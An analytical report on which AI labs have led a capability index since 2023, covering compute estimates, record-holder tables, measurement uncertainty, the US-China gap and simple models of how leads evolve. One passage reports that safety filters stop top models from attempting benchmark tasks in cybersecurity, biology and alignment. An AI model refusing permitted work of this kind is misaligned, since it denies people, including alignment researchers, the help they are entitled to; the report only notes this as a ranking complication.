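Grok 4 used about 7.6 times as much training compute as GPT-5 but scored three points lower. Epoch AI marks both compute figures as speculative, and the 90% interval for Grok 4's score runs from 144.7 to 153.7, so the two models may have been equally capable. Even then, xAI would have used far more compute without getting a better model than GPT-5. The compute estimates are firmer for Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude scored higher even though Grok 3 used more than ten times as much compute. Claude's reasoning training probably explains much of its advantage.

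GPT-5 also scored 12 points more than GPT-4.5 with less than a fifth of the compute, because OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. A count of the FLOP in the final training run leaves out the experiments OpenAI ran to learn how to do this. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had nearly three times as much computing capacity as SpaceXAI, the company that now develops Grok. The comparison therefore weakens the case for forecasts based on who will do the largest training run, but not for forecasts based on who has the most chips in total.

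### Where better methods come from

Whether a lab with fewer chips can make up the difference depends partly on where efficiency gains come from. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for that figure. They took a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute, and many overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains implied that the transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, but in practice it was 7.9 times as efficient.

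The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach's team extrapolated the two curves to the amounts of compute labs used in 2023 and could then explain a 3,360-fold gain. The transformer accounted for a factor of 352, and the advice of Hoffmann's team to train smaller models on more data accounted for another factor of 3.7. Together, these two factors multiply to about 1,300, which is 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

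The conclusion extrapolates a long way, from experiments that used at most 10^18 FLOP to models trained with about 10^23, as Epoch AI points out.

If the result holds, the regression can't fully separate compute from methods, because its equation assumes that a better method multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. Mertens and colleagues checked this assumption by letting β change over time. Their estimate rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, as it would if newer methods worked better at scale. But the increase was smaller than its standard error, so the data are consistent with both a constant factor and one that grows with scale.

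Methods that work better at scale favour the labs with the most chips, even when those methods are published. The transformer's inventors needed little hardware, as Sutskever rightly said, but most of its value went to labs that could train very large models. Finding such methods may also take a lot of compute. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reported that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and test. The team relied on a review of earlier work and some small experiments.

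Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that improvements in training data have had far more effect than most changes to algorithms. Labs used to train on barely filtered web pages. Now they clean their data heavily, generate some of it with other models and choose it to suit the tasks they care about.

Epoch AI's best guess is that better software, including data, reduces the training compute needed for a given capability about tenfold each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two networks have fairly similar designs. Better data could explain part of that gap, and also why models improved so much during 2025, when training compute grew little. But many of the underlying estimates treat all labs' software as equally good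 at any given time, and one critic calculated that this alone could make progress look up to nine times faster than it was.

The source of the gains affects what an outsider can predict. Gains from a published network design appear in the regression as shared progress, because any lab can copy the design. Gains from a private dataset appear as a developer effect or a model effect, and competitors can't estimate the dataset's quality from satellite pictures of a data centre.

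### How much compute each lab has

Outsiders can at least estimate the number of chips. Epoch AI gives these figures for December 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents:

| Lab | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
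| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's chip count from the 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity that OpenAI disclosed, using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling and the power each one needs. As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. This gave 1.64 million chips, close to the first estimate.

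The estimate for Anthropic is less certain because it starts from a figure of 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI gave in a memo to its own investors. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, only 42% of what OpenAI spent. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using chips designed by Amazon and Google.

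These totals include the chips that answer customers' questions. OpenAI used about half its compute for that work in 2025 and the other half for research and development. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving its models, according to Epoch AI, so about 60% went to training. With those proportions, OpenAI has about 1.2 times as much research compute as Anthropic based on the chip estimates, and twice as much based on cloud spending.

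Google's position depends on how it allocates its chips as well as how many it owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total and three times what DeepMind was using. Google rents out part of the rest, including to Anthropic. If it kept more for its own lab, DeepMind could pass OpenAI without Google buying more chips.

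The figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that shipments of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 came to 2 million H100 equivalents, more than the median estimate of any lab's entire capacity nine months earlier. It also estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute that quarter, and that its spending was growing 4 times a year, compared with 3 times for OpenAI. Applying those growth rates to the two companies' 2025 cloud spending would have led a forecaster to expect Anthropic to spend about 56% as much as OpenAI in 2026. But if OpenAI kept to its plan of $50 billion for the year, and its spending tripled between January and December, Anthropic was spending nearly three quarters as much by the third quarter. The spending figures may not cover exactly the same costs, but the gap between 56% and nearly three quarters is large enough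 to matter when using compute to predict the leader.

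## Which labs have held the lead since 2023

Before GPT-4, most people who followed AI would probably have named Google as the leader. Its researchers had invented the transformer in 2017, and a program from its subsidiary DeepMind had beaten one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Google's reputation came from research, since nobody yet published an index of publicly available language models.

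OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Google released PaLM 2 two months after GPT-4, and its largest version scored 114.7 on the ECI, compared with 126.2 for GPT-4. PaLM 2's 90% interval runs from 106 to 127, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but no Google model in Epoch AI's data passed GPT-4 until May 2024. Google had the ideas and the chips, but OpenAI had bet more heavily on scaling up one line of language models and releasing them to the public.

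### The record holders

The table lists every model that had the highest ECI score when it came out, using Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The last column gives the number of days until another model beat it.

| Release date | Model | Lab | ECI | 90% interval | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 | 40 |
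| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 | 34 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 | 38 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 | anchor | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 | 96 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 104 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | 16 |
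| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 55 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 | 58 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | anchor | 61 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 | 42 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 56 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | 28 |
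| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 49 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 47 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | still first on 1 September |

GPT-4's year in the lead is the exception. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI counted 17 leading models after GPT-4 and found that they typically led for about seven weeks. That analysis used another version of the index, in which GPT-5.5 Pro was still first, so its 17 models can't be exactly the 17 in the table. The table gives nearly the same result, with a median of 48 days for the 16 completed leads after GPT-4's.

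Those figures are for individual models, and a company keeps the lead when it replaces its own model. In eight of the table's 17 changes, one OpenAI model replaced another. Only the other nine moved the record to a different lab. OpenAI set 13 of the 18 records, Anthropic three and Google two.

Between 29 February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead, and 9 June 2026, when Fable 5 came out, there were 831 days. Adding up each lab's unbroken periods in front gives these totals:

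| Lab | Periods in the lead (days) | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 72 + 200 + 216 + 180 | 668 | 80% |
| Anthropic | 40 + 84 | 124 | 15% |
| Google | 16 + 23 | 39 | 5% |

Counting from GPT-4's release, OpenAI's share rises to 86%. Whenever another lab took the record during those 831 days, OpenAI took it back within twelve weeks, and its last three leads each lasted about six or seven months. The top model changes every seven weeks, but the leading company changed far less often.

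### From June to November 2026

Anthropic narrowly kept the record all summer. In July, its Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1, both within 1.5 points of Fable 5. The two newer models also tied for first on a coding index, each running in its own company's coding tool, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 2 September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra by 3 September, California time, since a Chinese news report on the launch, *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026), appeared early on 4 September in Beijing. Astra scored 166 in Lee's analysis and Fable 5.1 scored 164, so OpenAI took the lead from Anthropic, which had held it for 86 days. This was the tenth time the lead had passed from one lab to another. Over the 917 days from 29 February 2024 to 3 September 2026, OpenAI led for 668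 days (73%), Anthropic for 210 (23%) and Google for 39 (4%).

After that, ties make it hard to say which lab led on a given day. By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 169, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. Five models from three labs were within three points of each other, which is less than three months of progress at the recent pace. Google's previous release, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had scored only 157 in early September. In November, Hong named Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models, and they reportedly tied at about 174.

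### How firm the leads are

Whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.5 Pro leads depends on the version of the index. ProPakistani, a news site, reported Epoch AI's announcement that Fable 5 had taken first place by 161 to 160. GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 161.3 to 161.0 in the version Epoch AI used to analyse how long leads last, which includes a model released on 16 June. Fable 5 leads again in the September data, by 162.5 to 161.7. The order changed only because Epoch AI re-estimated the scores.

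If the errors in the September scores were independent and normally distributed, Fable 5's 0.8-point lead over GPT-5.5 Pro would mean about a 61% chance that it was the better model. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because errors that affect both models in the same way cancel out. If GPT-5.5 Pro was better, OpenAI led continuously from December 2025 until Anthropic released Fable 5.1, and Anthropic led for one day instead of 86.

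Google's lead in late 2025 is open to the same doubt. An older version of the index, which Epoch AI used to compare American and Chinese models, scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. It had no separate score for GPT-5.2 Pro, the model that takes the record from Google in the September table. On the older version, Google was still in front at the end of December, and its lead would have lasted 79 days instead of 23 if no other model overtook it before GPT-5.3 Codex.

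Most of the other changes in the leading lab are nearly as uncertain. In eight of the nine, the new leader's interval overlaps the old leader's interval or includes the old leader's score. The exception came in September 2024, when o1-mini beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.6 points.

Epoch AI counts any increase as a new lead. It expects that counting only statistically significant changes would lengthen several leads moderately, but the effect on which lab leads is larger. If a new model had to beat the current leader by at least one point, the nine changes of lab would fall to six. With a two-point requirement, there would be two: Google takes the record in November 2025, and OpenAI recovers it 23 days later. Anthropic would never lead. Such a rule favours whichever lab is already in front, which was usually OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the two-point mark by only 0.04. The exact count is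 therefore only a rough guide, but it does show that many of the changes depended on narrow margins.

Release dates also affect which lab leads, because labs that take turns releasing models will pass the record back and forth even if neither is gaining on the other. Fable 5 came out 47 days after GPT-5.5 Pro, and at 14 points a year the frontier rises by about 1.8 points in that time. If Anthropic and OpenAI had been exactly level and improving at that pace, Anthropic's newer model should have been ahead by about that much, but it was ahead by 0.8 points.

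Even the dates are uncertain. The September table dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March 2025, but Epoch AI's analysis of lead lengths says o1 led for only 98 days, which implies that Gemini came out on 25 March. Using the earlier date would take six days from OpenAI's total and raise Google's from 39 days to 45.

The choice of models to compare can make a lead look larger or smaller. Five of OpenAI's records belong to "Pro" models, which use more computing power on each answer than the standard versions. Excluding them wouldn't change which lab led on any date in the table, but it would change some margins a lot. In early June 2026, OpenAI's best standard model was GPT-5.5, at 158.7. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.8 points higher, so Anthropic's lead that summer looks much larger to a customer who wouldn't pay for a Pro model.

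### Models missing from the index

The record also leaves out models that a lab had built but not yet released. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025. Between those dates, Google took the record with Gemini 2.5 Pro and held it for 16 days. If the December version of o3 was about as good as the released version, OpenAI already had the better model throughout those 16 days. But OpenAI may have improved o3 before releasing it.

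Anthropic may have been in a similar position in the spring of 2026. Its April model, Claude Mythos Preview, is missing from the September table. Mantell and Stewart report that it scored 165 on a cybersecurity-only version of the ECI, while GPT-5.5, from the same month, scored 162. Some of the cybersecurity scores come from only a few tests, and the comparison leaves out GPT-5.5 Pro. The results are still some evidence that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI in at least one field before Fable 5 took the overall record in June.

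The delay can also be short. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October. At the pace of late 2026, though, two weeks of progress adds half a point, which is more than the margin by which Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4.

### Disagreements between rankings

Which lab leads can depend on the tests used. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines results on coding, science, factual knowledge and office work. The table compares the index's leader with the ECI's at four points in 2026.

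| Month | ECI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) |
| April | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
| October | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) and GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) and GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) |

The disagreement in February may have been due only to timing. The Decoder noted in *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that Artificial Analysis had not finished testing GPT-5.3 Codex. On the ECI, Opus 4.6 scored 155.0, which was 0.1 below the record that GPT-5.2 Pro held until that day.

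The two indexes agreed in April. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 led Artificial Analysis' index with 60 points, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied at 57. It also reports that GPT-5.5 did worse than its competitors on subjective evaluations.

By October the two indexes disagreed again about which company was first. Google led one, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 and GPT-6 Astra at about 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). On the other, Google's best model in Mantell and Stewart's list, Gemini 4 Argon, was three points behind the leader. Argon and Carbon are different models, which may explain part of the difference. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than its predecessor and passed Carbon and Opus 5.5, but not Fable 5.2.

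An overall score can also hide large differences between subjects. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and listed software engineering among the fields in which it was state of the art. Lee's breakdown supports the claim about general intelligence better than the one about software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the ECI, but it scored 164 on the software engineering version, three points below Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) found the two models level in one comparison, with Fable 5.1 running in Anthropic's coding tool. Astra cost about 40% less per task, which could have made it the better choice for a programmer on a budget.

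In November, the lead again varied across Artificial Analysis' tests. OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, led in scientific research workflows, building interactive 3D scenes and robotics. Fable 5.2 led in physics reasoning and was ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in factual knowledge. On Artificial Analysis' coding index, GPT-6.2 Astra was no better than GPT-6 Astra.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found the top two in the opposite order in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from eleven fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design, finance and law. When they launched it on 1 November, Claude Opus 5.5 was first with only 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had 19.3%, Fable 5.2 had 16.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon was fifth with 10.9%.

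If every task counts equally, first and second place are about six tasks apart, and two equally good models would often differ by that much by luck. Safety filters also complicate the ranking because they sometimes stop Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend). Kan and colleagues made a second ranking that left out those fields and gave partial credit in law and finance, and OpenAI stayed in first place. They argue that either ranking could be correct, since a refusal makes a model less useful but not less intelligent.

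The rankings agree much more about which models belong at the top than about their order. In November, the ECI, Artificial Analysis and GDPx all had Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the top two places. Kan and colleagues consider both decisively better than every other model. Some social media users had called Google's Gemini 4 Neon the best in the world, but Kan and colleagues suspect these users were judging how pleasant a model is to work with, on problems too easy to separate the strongest models.

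### Labs that have never led

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold every record in the ECI table. Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) have spent heavily without setting one. Meta's lab had almost as many chips as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and xAI trained Grok 4 with far more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-5.

Meta and xAI each came close to the lead once. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored 129.0 in July 2024, one point below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. xAI's Grok 4 scored 146.9 in July 2025, just below o3-pro's record of 147.5. The intervals for Grok 4 and o3-pro overlap so much that Grok 4 may actually have been the best public model for the four weeks before GPT-5 came out.

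Meta and xAI did not stay close to the frontier. Meta's next major model, Llama 4 Maverick, was more than eleven points behind it in April 2025. In August 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored 155.2 and xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 156.2, about seven and six points behind Fable 5, or roughly half a year. Grok 4.6 did better on some individual tests, such as a benchmark of business workflows where, according to Artificial Analysis, it scored 67%, two percentage points below GPT-6 Astra and seven above GPT-5.6 Sol.

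A gap like that is a poor reason to rule a company out, as Google's results in 2026 show. In February, its Gemini 3.1 Pro was 1.6 points behind the record, but in the 1 September data its best model was more than five points behind. Earlier in the year, Kan and colleagues' newsletter, SemiAnalysis, had published a prediction of Gemini's demise. After the Gemini 4 models came out, they wrote, "Clearly we were wrong." However, Google had already led twice and had far more chips than Meta or xAI.

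### American and Chinese models

The lead has moved between labs far more than between countries. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States (its data list Google DeepMind, which is based in London, under both the United States and the United Kingdom). Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Those data end in December 2025, so the table below gives a rough update based on the September 2026 table. It lists the first Chinese model to match or beat each record since GPT-5.

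| Record | Date | First Chinese model to match it | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 7 April 2026 | 8.0 months |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 7 April 2026 | 6.0 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | 19 May 2026 | 6.0 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July 2026 | 7.1 months |
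| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July 2026 | 5.3 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | none by 1 September | – | more than 5.9 months |

The delays are close to Epoch AI's earlier average and show no clear sign of shrinking. A two-point error in a model's score would shift a delay by about seven weeks, so the differences between the rows mean little. Mantell and Stewart report a similar gap in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

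At the recent pace, seven months of progress is about eight points. The lead passed to a different lab nine times in the record table, and only o1-mini took it by three points or more. A measurement error that could easily put the wrong American lab first would therefore be very unlikely to put a Chinese lab first.

Computing power is a likely reason for the gap. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* says the US has about ten times as much compute as China, because of Nvidia's chips and the export controls that keep them from China. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on shipping advanced chips, and had never been money. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with about a seventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. V4-Pro scored 149.2, less than a point below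 GPT-5, and came out eight and a half months later.

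## Whether a technical lead lasts

Chinese labs have trailed American ones by about seven months since 2023, without catching up or dropping out of contention. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken each other. How long a lead should last depends on how it affects later progress. It may have no effect, let rivals narrow the gap by copying the leader, or help the leader get further ahead.

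### Three models of a gap

Let G be the leader's ECI score minus the follower's. One equation covers all three possibilities:

G(t+1) = r·G(t) + d + e₁ − e₂

Here t counts months, e₁ and e₂ are the two labs' shocks for the month, and d is any steady advantage the leader has, such as a bigger budget. If r is below 1, the gap tends to shrink. If r is 1, the gap wanders, because each lab follows its own random walk of the kind Farmer and Lafond used. If r is above 1, the gap tends to grow, and the larger it is, the faster it grows.

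The wandering case is the easiest to work out. Suppose neither lab has a steady advantage and each lab's monthly shocks are independent, with standard deviation s. After t months the two labs have had 2t shocks between them, so the change in the gap has a standard deviation of s√(2t). The follower is ahead if the net shock in its favour is larger than today's gap, g:

P(follower ahead after t months) = Φ(−g / (s√(2t)))

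Φ(x) is the normal distribution function, the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below x standard deviations from its mean.

If one company leads by 2 points and each company's progress is subject to independent monthly shocks with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the follower has a 25% chance of being ahead after three months and a 37% chance after twelve. The standard deviation of the gap is 2.9 points at three months and 5.9 at twelve. These inputs are illustrative. Two points is about seven weeks of progress, and 1.2 is close to what the frontier's quarterly gains imply, though Google's results have been about twice as variable.

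The chance of at least one lead change during the year is twice as high, about 73%. Once the gap reaches zero, the follower is equally likely to finish the year ahead or behind, so only half of the years with a lead change end with the follower ahead. The 73% figure assumes that someone watches the gap continuously, whereas someone who compared the labs only once a month would see a change in about 61% of years.

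Small adjustments have modest effects. If the leader also gains a steady 0.2 points a month, the follower's twelve-month chance drops from 37% to 23%, but the chance of at least one lead change is still about 63%. If half the variance of each lab's shocks comes from events that affect both equally, the follower's twelve-month chance drops from 37% to 32%. Uncertainty about today's gap matters mostly in the short run. Measurement errors like those in the September ECI data would raise the follower's three-month chance from 25% to about 31%, but its twelve-month chance by only one percentage point.

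The next table compares the wandering gap with one that shrinks by 10% a month and one that grows by 10%, using the same illustrative gap and shocks. For two labs that start level, the last column gives the chance that whichever leads after one year also leads after two.

| Gap | Average gap after 12 months | Follower ahead after 3 months | Follower ahead after 12 months | One-year leader also leads after two |
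|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks (r = 0.9) | 0.6 | 29% | 44% | 59% |
| Wanders (r = 1) | 2.0 | 25% | 37% | 75% |
| Feeds on itself (r = 1.1) | 6.3 | 21% | 28% | 90% |

Even when gaps are self-reinforcing, a lab two points behind has a 28% chance of leading a year later. A few good months can put it in front, and its own lead then tends to grow. Self-reinforcing gaps therefore make next year's leader much easier to predict once one lab has pulled away, but the winner is still hard to predict while the labs are close.

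A lead can also level off when copying balances the leader's steady advantage. If a follower closes 10% of the gap each month while the leader's bigger budget adds 0.8 points to it, the gap settles at eight points.

### How methods spread

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by copying. Researchers gossip, change employers and reconstruct other labs' methods from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several labs produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 used 4 × 10^24 FLOP and, more speculatively, that o1 used ten times as much. Much of the benefit of copying may come from knowing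 that a method works, because a rival can then commit people and chips to it with less risk.

Copying still takes time. If a rival learned the leader's whole recipe on release day and began a three-month training run, the frontier would have advanced another 3.5 points by the time the rival matched the old model.

A lab can also train a model on a rival's outputs, which is usually called distillation. DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on the outputs of its own R1 model. The version with 32 billion parameters came close to R1 on a mathematics test (94.3% against 97.3%) but was further behind on graduate-level science questions (62.1% against 71.5%). The version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% and 33.8% on the same tests. Some skills evidently transfer more easily than others, and very small models are limited in how much they can learn this way.

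Distillation doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax, one of three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of training on Claude's outputs, may have collected 100 billion. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute a lab needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

Most of these routes run in both directions. Large labs read small labs' papers and hire their staff, and if both sides gain equally from copying, a tenfold compute gap remains a tenfold gap. The same routes could matter more among the top labs. Estimates of OpenAI's compute advantage over Anthropic in 2025 range from 1.2 to 2.5 times, so Anthropic had much less to make up through copying.

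Anthropic acts as if rivals could use what it knows. It said its cuts to METR's assessment of its research were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Even if no one copies its work, a leader can lose ground by pausing while its rivals continue. In August 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described a frontier that seemed almost paused. Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back, and OpenAI said it was pausing development on some while it worked through possible alignment problems.

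### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models provide the longest record of how far followers trail leaders. Epoch AI first estimated their average lag in October 2025, at three months, or about 7 ECI points. In May 2026, it estimated an average lag of four months, or 8 points, for the period since January.

The lag in months doesn't match the lag in points, since at 14 points a year, eight points take nearly seven months to gain. Part of the difference may come from the date of measurement, because a lag measured on the day an open model is released leaves out the wait for the next one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 and was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, though only the date had changed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight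 model, was 177 days behind.

The choice of test affects the measured lag even more. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions labs cannot train on. In cybersecurity, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open-weight model of June 2026 was four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for earlier models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on judging photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, a task few labs are likely to have trained for. Four months is therefore a reasonable figure for well-known benchmarks but probably too short for unfamiliar work.

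In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). In their account, one lab jumps ahead in each era, others work out what it did, and the gap closes. They found that open models matched the first closed model of each new era in half the time it took in the previous era.

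This is consistent with a steady lag, because the first closed model of an era isn't the frontier for long. An open lab can match it sooner each time and still be several months behind the closed models that followed. Three eras also provide only two comparisons, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the models and benchmarks for each era by their own judgement. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will do well in repetitive automation. Another Interconnects article describes them as perpetually catching up, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

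The model with a shrinking gap and a steady disadvantage fits this record best of the three. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025 and Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026. A gap that drifted randomly with the illustrative shocks would typically move by about eight points in two years, or seven months of progress, and would have no tendency to return. The comparison somewhat overstates how well followers keep up, since the best open-weight model comes from whichever open lab has done well lately. Raschka also points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

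### Revenue and chips

A better model can bring in more revenue, which can buy chips that help produce the next model. Interconnects argues that in the long run the contest between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, because only real revenue leads to further investment.

The sums are large enough. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at more than $65 billion in August 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on compute that summer.

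It is less clear whether the loop is strong enough to make a gap grow. According to Mertens and colleagues' equation, a lab with 1.5 times its rival's compute gains 0.14 in log-odds. That is worth between 0.7 and 1.7 points on the ECI, using the two benchmark slopes Epoch AI gives as examples (0.21 and 0.08). To keep the loop going, a lead of only a point or so would have to let the lab spend 50% more than its rival, which seems a lot to expect from a few weeks' progress. However, the equation covers only the final training run, and labs can also use extra chips for experiments.

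Customers can supply feedback as well as money. Interconnects suggests that closed labs could use reinforcement learning directly on this feedback, which a lab that gives away its weights may never see.

A chip shortage preserves a lead in compute, but the lab with the most compute may not have the best model. Google owned far more chips than any other company at the end of 2025, but it trailed the leader by several points throughout the following summer. Anthropic caught up with OpenAI, which had more compute and had held the record for most of the previous two years. Both cases suggest that revenue and chips don't make leads grow quickly.

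The loop looks stronger between countries. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Nathan Lambert, who has spoken to most of the prominent Chinese labs, told PodRocket that they were very short of resources and had no immediate way to train at the scale of the big American labs. Epoch AI thinks export controls and China's difficulties in making chips will probably keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap may be widening.

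### AI systems that speed up AI research

A lab might also use its lead to do research faster. The argument runs as follows.

1. A lab can use its newest model for research before its rivals have anything as good.
2. A better model speeds up research more than a worse one does.
3. Faster research produces the next improvement sooner.

Therefore, a lab that is ahead will tend to get further ahead.

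In April 2026, *Keeping up with the GPTs* treated the use of AI in AI research as a wildcard. The leading companies can run more copies of better models on their own research, so their lead in capability could grow even if their lead in compute didn't. Epoch AI thought the gains from this were noticeable at that point but not yet large enough to change the competition.

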